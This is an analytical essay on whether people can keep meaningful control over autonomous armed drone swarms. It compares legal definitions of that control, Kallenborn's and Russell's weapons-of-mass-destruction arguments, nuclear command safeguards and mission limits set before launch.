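# Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Swarms and the Comparison with Nuclear Command

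## What a weapon swarm is and what human control means

An autonomous weapon swarm is a group of armed drones that communicate with each other, adjust to each other's movements, and can find and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The drones may fly, drive, or travel on or under water. Armed forces want them because many cheap machines working together can search a large area, keep operating when some are lost, or reach an air-defence battery in greater numbers than it can shoot down.

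The same features make it hard to say who is in control. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes the chair's summary of a 2016 meeting held under the treaty. According to that summary, it was unclear how people could keep meaningful control over force once swarms came into use.

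Analysts take roughly four positions on human control of weapon swarms. Some think nobody can control a large swarm after launch. Others think a commander can, by deciding beforehand where, when and what the swarm may attack. A third group wants to borrow safeguards from nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Critics reply that a nuclear missile and a cheap drone have too little in common for the comparison to help.

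### What makes a group of drones a swarm

The term "swarm" has no agreed definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli proposed a working definition of a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal together. Size is a poor test of whether a group of machines is a swarm, and experts disagree on the minimum, with some accepting two machines and others wanting at least forty. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, then a record, but an external computer commanded each one and no drone made its own decisions. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests the word "proto-swarm" for attacks that use many systems at once without coordination among them.

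Someone who launches a swarm chooses a task, which the drones' software divides up, rather than choosing fifty targets as they would by sending fifty uncoordinated drones to fifty sets of coordinates.

Some writers define "swarm" more strictly. In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, Bates and Quick (2025) imagine two forces of 500 drones each. On the Blue side, one operator runs scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy by itself. The Red drones share a single picture of the battle over short-range links, assign themselves one target each, and carry on when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick count only Red as a swarm, and they had seen no evidence of a real one anywhere. Bates runs a company that licenses software of the kind Red would need, so she has a commercial interest in the distinction. Their definition is also too narrow for questions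 of control, because Blue's drones, too, choose their targets without human approval.

Many swarms carry no weapons and only gather information. The hard case is the fully autonomous armed swarm, which moves and selects targets by itself. (The analyst Zachary Kallenborn's term is "armed fully autonomous drone swarm".)

### Four command structures

Nobody can steer every drone in a large group by hand, so a person gives an order to the group and software turns it into movements for each drone. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four structures for doing this, from most to least centralised, and Verbruggen uses the same four.

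Under central control, one drone acts as leader. The others send it their sensor data, and it computes a plan and assigns each of them a task, much as air traffic control coordinates aircraft while the pilots fly them. This produces a workable plan quickly and makes the group's behaviour fairly predictable. But because all data and orders pass through the leader, the arrangement needs high bandwidth, and an enemy who destroys or jams the leader can cripple the whole group. Designers can reduce that risk by setting an order of succession, for instance by tail number, provided the successors carry the equipment to lead.

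In a hierarchical swarm, squad leaders sit between the top and the rest. They can react faster to nearby events, and one broken link no longer stops the whole swarm. But orders have to pass through several layers, and the delay grows with the size of the group, so one expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that the structure suits small groups best.

Coordination by consensus needs no leader. The drones exchange messages and settle on a plan by voting or by auction. In an auction, each drone's software might compute how easily that drone could reach a target, and the drone with the best bid takes the job. Low-bandwidth links between the drones are enough, and the swarm can survive the loss of any one drone. However, agreement can take several rounds, and Verbruggen reports that people cannot easily see it forming, so an operator has trouble judging how close the drones are to a decision.

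Emergent coordination can work without direct messages. Each drone reacts to what its neighbours are doing, as starlings and fish do, or to traces that other drones have left in the surroundings. The result is emergent behaviour, an orderly pattern that nobody programmed into any single drone. Scharre points out that jamming cannot break up such a group because there are no radio signals to jam. However, its commander is much less able to predict specific actions.

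That immunity covers only the coordination among the drones. A person must still send any order to stop, and jamming may have blocked the channel. So the structures that survive best in contested airspace are also the ones whose behaviour a commander can least foresee, and they can keep operating after the commander has lost contact. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared control architectures on resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and how far an operator can still influence the swarm, and found none that did best on all five. They advise choosing by mission, since resilience and speed may matter most against air defences, and predictability against soft targets. One swarm can also mix methods, for example by sharing data through consensus while following a leader's route.

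### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons usually describe the human role by its place in a loop that runs from finding a target to striking it. An attack on one target, from selection to strike, is called an engagement. A person is in the loop if the weapon needs their approval for each attack. A person is on the loop if they can stop an attack that the machine has begun. A person is out of the loop if they can neither approve nor stop an attack.

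Weapons that can attack without a human approving each target existed before the debate over autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets by themselves while a human supervisor watches and can switch them off. Israel's Harpy NG is closer to full autonomy. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy, and no operator has to intervene after activation, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. A swarm could operate at any of these levels of human control. For example, an operator who picks a target and authorises the group to attack it is in the loop, even if the drones work out which of them is nearest and carries the right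 warhead.

A person in the loop needs information to have meaningful control over a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. This person fires the weapon every time but has no meaningful control over it, because he has no information about the target or the consequences.

Real operators know more than that, but how much more depends on the system's design. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. Commanders of the naval Aegis system write a set of rules for each mission, and someone must insert a physical key before the system can fire. Patriot operators choose among pre-programmed modes on a display. She reports one interpretation, that Aegis carries out the commander's intentions while Patriot carries out those of its designers and testers.

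*The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains more generally how a person nominally in charge can lose control. People working with fast machines fall back on quick, automatic reasoning. They tend to trust a computer's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit called automation bias. They often cannot inspect the data or the calculation behind the recommendation. They may also have no time, which training cannot fix, since ship defences such as Phalanx detect, evaluate and respond within seconds. According to the essay, training might correct the automatic reasoning and automation bias, though AI makes it harder for operators to form an accurate idea of how the system works.

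### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of war, gives a rough idea of what the person in control must be able to judge, mainly through three duties. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precaution, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians.

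Distinction is at least partly a recognition problem, and better sensors might ease it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose early work Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thought that machines without fear or anger might one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he called the remaining technical problems daunting. Proportionality is harder to delegate to a machine. Lawyers and states disagree about what to weigh and how to treat uncertainty. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argues that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. On this view, a person has to make a moral judgment and answer for it, and a better algorithm could not replace that judgment.

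A commander can take precautions by checking for civilians before launching a swarm, but the check becomes outdated while the drones search. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, read Article 57 as requiring human judgment for each attack. They present this as an inference about what the drafters intended, and they concede that it has a large gap, because the law does not settle in practical terms what counts as one attack. A single attack can involve several strikes on several objects, but the law leaves partly open how far apart the objects may be and how long the attack may last. If a swarm hunting across a valley for an hour counts as one attack, a commander can fulfil all three duties before launch.

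### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the same paper, which Article 36 wrote in response to a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that moving from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data was "only a small technical step", and that this would be lawful so long as the system properly assessed the legal principles. Both statements could be true if "control" meant very little. Somebody always sets some of a mission's parameters, and Article 36 insisted that this alone is not enough.

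It asked for three things in each individual attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for selecting each object, the aim of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

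That last condition constrains swarms the most, and it soon began to drop out of the phrase. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014) observed that people were calling for meaningful human control without adding "over individual attacks", so they could equally mean control over the weapon system or over its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit this "constructive ambiguity" with helping the idea win over states that disagreed about nearly everything else.

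Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that soldiers already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. Nobody could ever call back a stone from a catapult. They therefore rejected the demand of another campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that a commander have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly breaking off the attack. Their own definition has three components:

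- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that control over its use is effective.

The catapult is a less reassuring precedent than it seems, because its stone lands within seconds, roughly where the crew aimed it, while a swarm may spend an hour choosing targets. Horowitz and Scharre recognize part of this difference. They note that a failing autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets, so they treat controllability as a matter of design and testing.

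Roff and Moyes, the latter then managing partner of Article 36, also focused on individual attacks but described control more fully, through four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. Humans must act in a timely way, and timely intervention must be possible. Someone must also be accountable to a certain standard. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where machines act faster than people, the intervention may come from another system. But they hold that orders from a general at the strategic or operational level cannot replace control at the tactical level, where the attacks take place.

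The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, used theories of free will to explain human control. They asked what makes an action someone's own and extended the answer to actions people carry out through machines. Their account sets two conditions for human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, if children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and change course as its users' reasons require. Good past results do not prove that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

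The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may hold him or her responsible for its effects. The condition is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose earlier to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the engineers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commander, and the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

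### One swarm under four definitions

Suppose a commander gives forty drones an hour to destroy missile launchers in a valley where recent reconnaissance shows no civilians. The drones divide the targets among themselves by auction. Soon after launch, the enemy jams their link to the commander. After ten minutes, the drones destroy a launcher in an empty field. After fifty minutes, they destroy another beside a road that refugees have just begun to use.

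Horowitz and Scharre could well find meaningful control here. The commander made an informed decision, and the lost link alone does not rule out control, since Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall. The only doubt is whether the information from before the launch was still enough to ensure that the second strike was lawful. It probably was not if anyone could have foreseen the refugees.

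The commander most likely lacked control by Article 36's definition. Two strikes forty minutes apart, in different surroundings, look like two separate attacks, and no person considered the second. If the launchers had been side by side and destroyed at the same time, the same commander using the same drones might have met the definition.

Roff and Moyes would reach a similar verdict, since they rule out a weapon that moves from one attack to the next without a human order. The jamming would also matter to them, because it removed the commander's chance to intervene. An onboard rule that ended the mission when the link dropped might have fixed that second problem.

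For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, meaningful human control depends on how the drones would have behaved had the facts been different, and does not require a human decision close to each strike. If the software would reliably have held fire on detecting refugees close enough to be hurt, and the commander understood both the software and his own responsibility, the swarm was under meaningful human control at minute fifty even though nobody was watching. If the software only matched the shape of a launcher, the swarm was outside the control of a commander who wanted to spare civilians, even at minute ten, when it harmed no one. They accept the odd corollary that a commander who knew the drones ignored civilians, and launched them anyway to gain an advantage, would have been in control, because the weapon responded to his reasons, even though they were bad. Control in their sense makes an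 attack attributable to someone but does not make it lawful.

Most of this disagreement comes from two questions: how much fighting one "attack" can cover, and whether software that responds correctly may replace a person's judgment at the time. Better drones alone will not settle either question.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear forces have their own control problem. Peter Feaver, the American political scientist who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), named it the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. According to a commentary in the online security journal War on the Rocks, governments want both because deterrence is thought to depend on certain retaliation, even after a surprise attack, while political control requires that no accident or unauthorised person ever set off a weapon. Scott Sagan, in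 a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, wrote that American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible". Political leaders expected them to be ready to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day and in any circumstances.

Feaver's two demands correspond to positive control, which ensures that forces carry out a valid order, and negative control, which prevents any use without one. Measures that strengthen one often weaken the other. A permissive action link, which keeps a weapon locked until someone enters the right code, guards against theft and mutiny but can block a legitimate launch if the code never arrives. Pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use force under stated conditions, keeps retaliation possible if the capital is destroyed but lets more people make the decision.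 Arceneaux (2015) built on Feaver's framework to study South Asia in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, and argued in a later essay that states which delegate nuclear use to lower commanders early in a crisis endanger strategic stability. Designers face a similar choice, on a smaller scale, about what a swarm should do when it loses its radio link. They favour positive control if they let it finish the mission, whereas making it stop favours negative control but allows any enemy who can jam the link to disable the swarm.

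## The case that large swarms cannot be meaningfully controlled

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, has made the most detailed case that a swarm can grow too large for people to control. He was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons. In the film, swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Russell said it showed how such weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction, a term that usually covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, asked whether Russell was right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

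1. Swarms scale cheaply. Drones are easy to buy, and once someone has written the software that coordinates them, others can copy it.
2. Each added drone makes control harder, because an operator has to follow what it sees, what threatens it and what it is supposed to do.
3. Builders therefore hand more of the work to software, in the end including the choice of targets.
4. Software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians.
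5. A large swarm that picks its own targets can therefore kill on a mass scale and cannot confine the killing to soldiers. Weapons of mass destruction share those two features, so the swarm belongs among them.

Kallenborn counts only fully autonomous armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction, a narrower claim than his title might suggest. If a person picks the targets, he regards a swarm as morally no different from any other long-range munition. His argument therefore depends heavily on the predictions that builders will automate targeting and that the software will do it badly.

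### From cheap drones to automated targeting

Drones are already cheap enough to fly in large numbers. In October 2016 an American fighter jet released 103 small Perdix drones, which engineering students at MIT had designed from commercial parts. The drones flew in formation and shared information. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn also cites Intel's drone displays, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. Drones in such light shows do not coordinate, so they are evidence only about price. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reports that China's army showed one operator controlling 200 drones in early 2026, far fewer than the thousands the argument depends on.

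Nobody knows how many drones would amount to mass destruction. In a 2021 article, Kallenborn wrote that 39,000 armed drones could match the harm done at Nagasaki. His 2020 study gives 39,000 as the low estimate of deaths there, so he seems to assume that every drone kills one person and that defenders stop none. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets. At that rate the attacker would need about 156,000, though far fewer drones would be lost against an undefended crowd than against an army. Kallenborn had used a figure of a million drones for the same comparison on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021).

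On the podcast he explained the control problem by comparing a swarm operator with a security guard. A guard can watch fifty video feeds because they show empty corridors where nothing happens. In battle the cameras move, people enter and leave the picture, and the enemy tries to deceive the operator.

That makes control hard, but Kallenborn is less clear about whether it makes control impossible. He said on the podcast that humans can't manage huge numbers of drones. But in the Modern War Institute article he wrote only that control of a truly massive swarm "may be impossible", and in his study he asked researchers to find the size at which control breaks down. He also considered adding more operators. His main objection was that they would cancel the savings that make swarms attractive, and he called one operator per attack drone infeasible only for swarms of tens or hundreds of thousands.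 For smaller swarms, the obstacle is cost, and an army that wanted more supervision could pay for it.

Viveros Álvarez (2024), a legal adviser at Mexico's Supreme Court and a member of a UN advisory body on AI, goes further in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. She argues that an operator's mental capacity fails once a swarm numbers in the thousands, so large swarms are inherently indiscriminate and disproportionate. Her conclusion follows only if control means attending to every drone. Article 36's definition comes close to this, because it requires human judgment in each individual attack, and a thousand drones scattered over a city would make more separate attacks than one person could consider. Horowitz and Scharre's definition requires an informed decision about the use of the weapon, which a swarm's size alone does not rule out.

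Armies also have reasons other than workload to automate targeting. A swarm that picks its own targets can keep fighting if an enemy jams its communications or kills its operator, and it can fire sooner than a distant human could. But Kallenborn calls the incentives mixed. A coding error might cause a swarm to kill its owner's troops, or to stray into a neutral country and draw that country into the war, and more complex software gives hackers more to attack. He concludes only that fully autonomous armed swarms might plausibly emerge.

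More recent practice is mixed. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Western programmes aim to automate sensing and coordination while leaving the decision to use force to people. But Semafor says that fully autonomous weapons are already in use and that Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

Kallenborn doubts that software can reliably distinguish lawful targets from protected people. It has to tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps through rain or shadow, and then judge whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer. A soldier in uniform may be sick or wounded and therefore protected, unless he is pointing a weapon. Arkin hopes that fearless machines will outdo soldiers, but Kallenborn replies that freedom from emotion helps only once a machine has nearly human judgment. Arkin also argues that robots can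 be slower to fire because they are expendable, but Kallenborn expects armies to protect drones they have paid for. He grants that future technology might ease the problem. In his study he limits the claim to the near term, whereas in his Modern War Institute article he calls the inability to make these distinctions inherent. The near-term claim is more defensible, because a defect that better software could remove is not inherent in the weapon.

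Kallenborn's claim about distinction was also a forecast about the near term, made in 2020. Recognition software has improved in the six years since, but it is unclear how much this helps in identifying people on a battlefield. Semafor mentions a roboticist who argues that autonomous weapons are more discriminating than scared soldiers. Choussat expects drones to advance quickly, but wrote in July 2026 that only humans could tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. Neither gives error rates from realistic trials. Kallenborn's claim now looks less secure, but nobody has refuted it.

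Swarm size matters because of how errors spread. The number of errors alone is a weak argument against swarms. If the software picks a wrong target once in a thousand attacks, a rate Kallenborn uses as an illustration, 10,000 drones attacking once each will hit about ten wrong targets, but 10,000 separate missiles with the same error rate would do as much harm.

Coordination can make errors much worse by spreading them from one drone to others. If each drone has an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 10,000 makes a mistake is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent, and drones that act on its report repeat the mistake. Viveros Álvarez imagines a drone that marks a school bus as a target and leads the rest to attack other school buses. Designers could require two drones to agree before either attacks. If their errors were independent, this would cut the rate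 from one in a thousand to one in a million, but drones with the same software and sensors tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

### Small swarms and swarms at sea

Kallenborn accepts that ten drones with small explosives are not a weapon of mass destruction. He writes that an attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might justify outside military intervention, while an attack on a military base by two drones during a war probably would not. He suggests drawing the line with a "swarm score", based on the number of armed drones and the size and type of their munitions, but he does not set a threshold. He doesn't think this weakens his argument, because almost any weapon of mass destruction can come in trivially small amounts.

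The argument applies only to large swarms, and the forty drones over the valley in the earlier example are probably too few to count as one. Their software could still mistake refugees for soldiers. That danger to civilians comes from the drones' autonomy, so it exists even with a single drone, and a larger swarm multiplies it.

Recognition is easier at sea because no trees or buildings hide a ship on the open ocean, and warships have distinctive shapes and guns. Kallenborn accepts this but still calls the task a major challenge.

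Location matters on land too. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can select targets by itself, but he thinks it is unlikely to shoot a civilian because it stands in the demilitarised zone and cannot move. If it had wheels, it might follow a target out of the zone. Reliably keeping a swarm inside an area without civilians would therefore remove much of the danger he describes, even if the software got no better at telling civilians from combatants.

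### What the label would change

The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no settled meaning. Kallenborn cites a review that found twenty definitions in the US government alone. He asked instead why officials treat these weapons as a separate category and found three reasons: the scale of the harm, moral objections to weapons that cannot spare civilians, and unusual ways of killing, such as disease, asphyxiation and radiation. Fully autonomous armed swarms share the first two but kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. This difference need not exclude them from the category, because radiological weapons are included even though, by Kallenborn's own account, they do not easily cause mass casualties.

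Swarms may be more comparable to chemical and some biological weapons than to nuclear ones. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of a talk by Kallenborn, likens them to chemical weapons and to biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, but only "potentially" to low-yield nuclear weapons. On the podcast, he agreed that nuclear weapons should remain the greater concern.

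His study also found that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent. A deterrent must be reliable enough for the enemy to believe the threat, but defenders can use guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming and nets against drones. A large swarm is also loud and easy to see, while nuclear missiles can be hidden in submarines. He thought swarms would work much better against infantry or crowds of civilians. In his 2021 article, however, he wrote that swarms may be useful deterrents for states without nuclear weapons.

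Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which restrict where states may place such weapons but do not define the term. Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, would probably need new wording to cover swarms. Kallenborn also expects the label to affect decisions about military intervention. In a 2012 poll, 17 per cent of Americans supported US military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent said they would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

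The label would not ban the use of swarms in war. Viveros Álvarez concedes that it might not restrict them immediately, but hopes that stigma would deter states. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so the label would restrict where states station swarms and whom they supply more than it would change a commander's duties in battle.

### Russell's argument about scale

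Russell uses the same label for a different reason. If every weapon needs a person to direct it, an attacker who wants to use a thousand times as many weapons has to find a thousand times as many people. Autonomous weapons remove that limit. Russell (2022) imagines a shipping container holding a million small drones that could all operate at once. On the podcast he compared this with Google, which handles billions of searches by buying computers rather than hiring billions of people. *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2023) supports his view and quotes his summary that "you can launch as many as you want".

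Russell calls the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". His concern, unlike Kallenborn's, is selectivity. He fears a swarm that finds exactly the people its owner wants dead, such as all males aged 12 to 60 in a city or all members of an ethnic group, and he thinks both sides of the debate have worried too much about targeting accuracy. Better recognition software would weaken Kallenborn's argument but increase the danger Russell describes.

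Russell's main concern is therefore that other people lose the chance to refuse, rather than that the owner loses control. A swarm that commits a massacre on command does what its owner wants, and by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account that owner could well be in control. DroneXL reports a similar warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that one person could direct a large network of armed drones and bypass the legal and ethical checks in an ordinary military. Russell adds that swarm attacks can grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold, and he sees this as a bigger difference from nuclear weapons than the lack of radioactive damage.

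Paul Scharre called the film *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction" (excerpted by his think tank, CNAS, 2017). He disputed four assumptions, listed in Mind Matters (2018): that governments will mass-produce tiny drones for mass killing, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep such weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. After Russell and his colleagues replied, Scharre wrote that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree about how politics and institutions will respond (excerpted by CNAS, 2018).

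Russell cites the 75 million Kalashnikov rifles in private hands when discussing terrorists' access to autonomous weapons. But he thinks a few people in a garage could build tens of weapons, while killing everyone in a city would take large-scale manufacturing, which governments can regulate. So removing the human operator removes one limit on the scale of an attack, but others remain, including the need for factories and the target's defences.

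### Mass killing without new technology

Choussat argues that drones built for mass killing need no new technology because they don't have to distinguish between targets. On a battlefield, a drone has to avoid friendly troops, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, which he accepts still takes human pilots. An attacker who wants to kill civilians at random needs none of this, since the software only has to recognise a human being, and drones can already follow people and navigate inside buildings.

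This avoids the dispute over recognition accuracy, but only for attackers who do not care whom they kill. The claim is also weaker than it first appears, because Choussat means only that the components exist and allows that fitting them into a small, cheap weapon may take some years.

Readers of a cross-post of the essay, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, objected that someone who wants to kill a whole population can already use gas, bombs or a siege, and that most armed forces want to spare some people. Choussat replied that terrorism and deterrence are exceptions. He also thinks drones have advantages over other weapons of mass destruction, because sanctions can hardly stop trade in their parts and an attacker could confine the threat to one city.

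His view conflicts with Kallenborn's 2020 judgment on deterrence. Choussat responds to the point about defences that nets and electromagnetic pulse weapons cannot cover a whole city, and that jamming does nothing to a drone that makes all its decisions on board. He may be right about cities, but neither he nor Kallenborn can point to a real attack by a large autonomous swarm. Like Russell, he describes an attacker who gets the result he wants. That is a reason to restrict these weapons, but it does not show that a careful commander would lose control of one.

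### Kallenborn's case against a broad ban

In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction*, Kallenborn nevertheless opposes a broad ban on autonomous weapons because they are hard to define. Ceasefire.ca, a Canadian disarmament site, reports that he also thinks such a ban may be impossible to achieve. He favours narrower measures, such as norms or a treaty on swarms, sharing technology to defend against them, and Security Council action to keep them from terrorists.

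Russell would prefer a total ban but has considered a compromise that would outlaw only small anti-personnel weapons. Its model is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell calls this better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to keep pushing against the size limit. He also thinks that by adopting it the world would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill.

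## The case that control can be kept by setting limits before launch

Some analysts think people can command a swarm much as an officer commands a company of soldiers. The officer decides what the soldiers are to do, where, until when and against whom, and answers for that order. Kallenborn argues that a swarm's operator loses control because nobody can follow thousands of drones at once. But an officer who sends a company into a forest cannot follow each soldier either, and few people would call the company uncontrolled.

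Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. Petraeus is a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. They expect drones to fight in formations as large as a battalion, coordinate among themselves, and keep going when jamming cuts their links. They think an army that waits for a person to approve each attack will lose to one that doesn't. They therefore argue that commanders should do most of their work before launch, by translating their intent into terms precise enough for software to execute. People would still make the decisions about escalation, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike helps or harms the political aims of the war.

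They compare this with delegating to trusted subordinates, though they add that software needs far more explicit instructions. It needs instructions even for conditions the commander did not anticipate, and this is where the comparison is weakest. A lieutenant who finds a wedding party at the target will usually notice that the order did not foresee it. Software can hold fire or fly home by default, but it must first detect that something is unusual, which is a hard recognition problem.

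Horowitz and Scharre make a legal argument for the same position. They distinguish two views of meaningful human control. The first treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the existing law of war. The second treats it as an extra requirement, so that a weapon that met every existing rule would still be unlawful without it. They find three problems in the literature that the extra requirement might solve: nobody would be accountable for a malfunction, people would lose moral responsibility for killing, and the weapon might be unsafe. Limits set before launch help with the first two, because a named person has chosen the limits. They help less when a fault causes a swarm to exceed its limits, since that person did not choose the targets it then hit.

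Merel Ekelhof, co-author of the UNIDIR swarm study, came to a related view by studying how air forces choose targets. Planners, intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders settle most questions before a pilot takes off, and a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on assigned coordinates may never see what it hits. If that bomb is under human control, much of the control comes from the organisation and little from the pilot. This is a fair description of modern air war, but the planners of such a raid usually know which building they are attacking, while an order to a swarm may describe only a kind of object and leave software to find examples.

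### Four ways to steer a swarm

An operator who cannot fly each drone still needs some means of turning intentions into group behaviour. Engineers have four main ones.

An operator can choose a tactic, or "play", from a playbook like a sports team's. A play might be to search an area in lanes, approach from three sides, or scatter and regroup. The operator picks one and fills in details such as the place and the number of drones. This is the most predictable option because testers can study each play beforehand in simulation and in trials. They also have to study each switch from one play to another (ninety for a playbook of ten), because drones halfway through a search may behave oddly when the operator orders an attack.

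An operator can also keep the tactic but change its parameters. Some of these are plainly technical, like the spacing between drones or their maximum height, but others only look technical. Suppose the software attacks only when it is at least 90 per cent confident that it has found the right kind of vehicle. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent should prevent some wrongful attacks and lose some real targets, so whoever sets it is deciding how much risk civilians will bear. If an engineer set the threshold at the factory, the commander may not know that anyone made that decision.

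Steering a lead unit is more direct. The operator pilots one or a few drones, and the rest follow by their ordinary rules for keeping up with neighbours. This method takes little of the operator's attention but requires a working link to the leader. Changes in the leader's movement take time to spread through the group, and a leader that turns too sharply can leave some drones behind.

The fourth method is to place virtual markers on the map that the drones share. Some attract drones and some repel them. In a common design, each drone's software adds up a pull towards the goal, a push away from neighbours that are too close, and a push from each repelling marker that grows as the drone approaches. A repelling marker over a hospital will therefore usually keep drones away, but a strong enough pull from a target on the far side can outweigh the push. A commander who wants no drone over the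 hospital needs a hard rule that overrides the sum, but the marker and the rule can look identical on an operator's screen.

Operators can use all four methods during a mission while communications last. Under jamming, they have only the plays, settings and markers they loaded before launch. The markers also depend on the drones knowing their own location, which an enemy can disrupt by interfering with satellite navigation.

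### Limits in the mission order

Besides steering how a swarm moves and behaves, a commander has to limit what it may destroy. The constraints Petraeus and Flanagan list are geographic boundaries, time limits, permitted targets, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting the mission.

Limits on area and duration are the easiest to enforce, since a drone needs only its position and the time to apply them. They also do the most to keep the commander's knowledge relevant, because staff can examine a small area shortly before launch and say with some confidence who is in it.

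Limits on target type can also make it easier to establish that a target is lawful. Some objects, such as air-defence radars, are military by nature, so recognising one correctly is most of what is needed to establish that it is a lawful target. Lorries are harder to judge because they can be military or civilian, and people are harder still, for the reasons Kallenborn gives.

A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage if all other controls fail, but it is harder to enforce than it sounds. For example, a swarm might be allowed twelve strikes, with its drones keeping a shared count. If jamming splits the swarm in two before the first strike, each half could still make twelve, for a total of twenty-four. The reliable solution is to divide the allowance among the drones before launch, most simply by arming only twelve of them, with one single-use warhead each.

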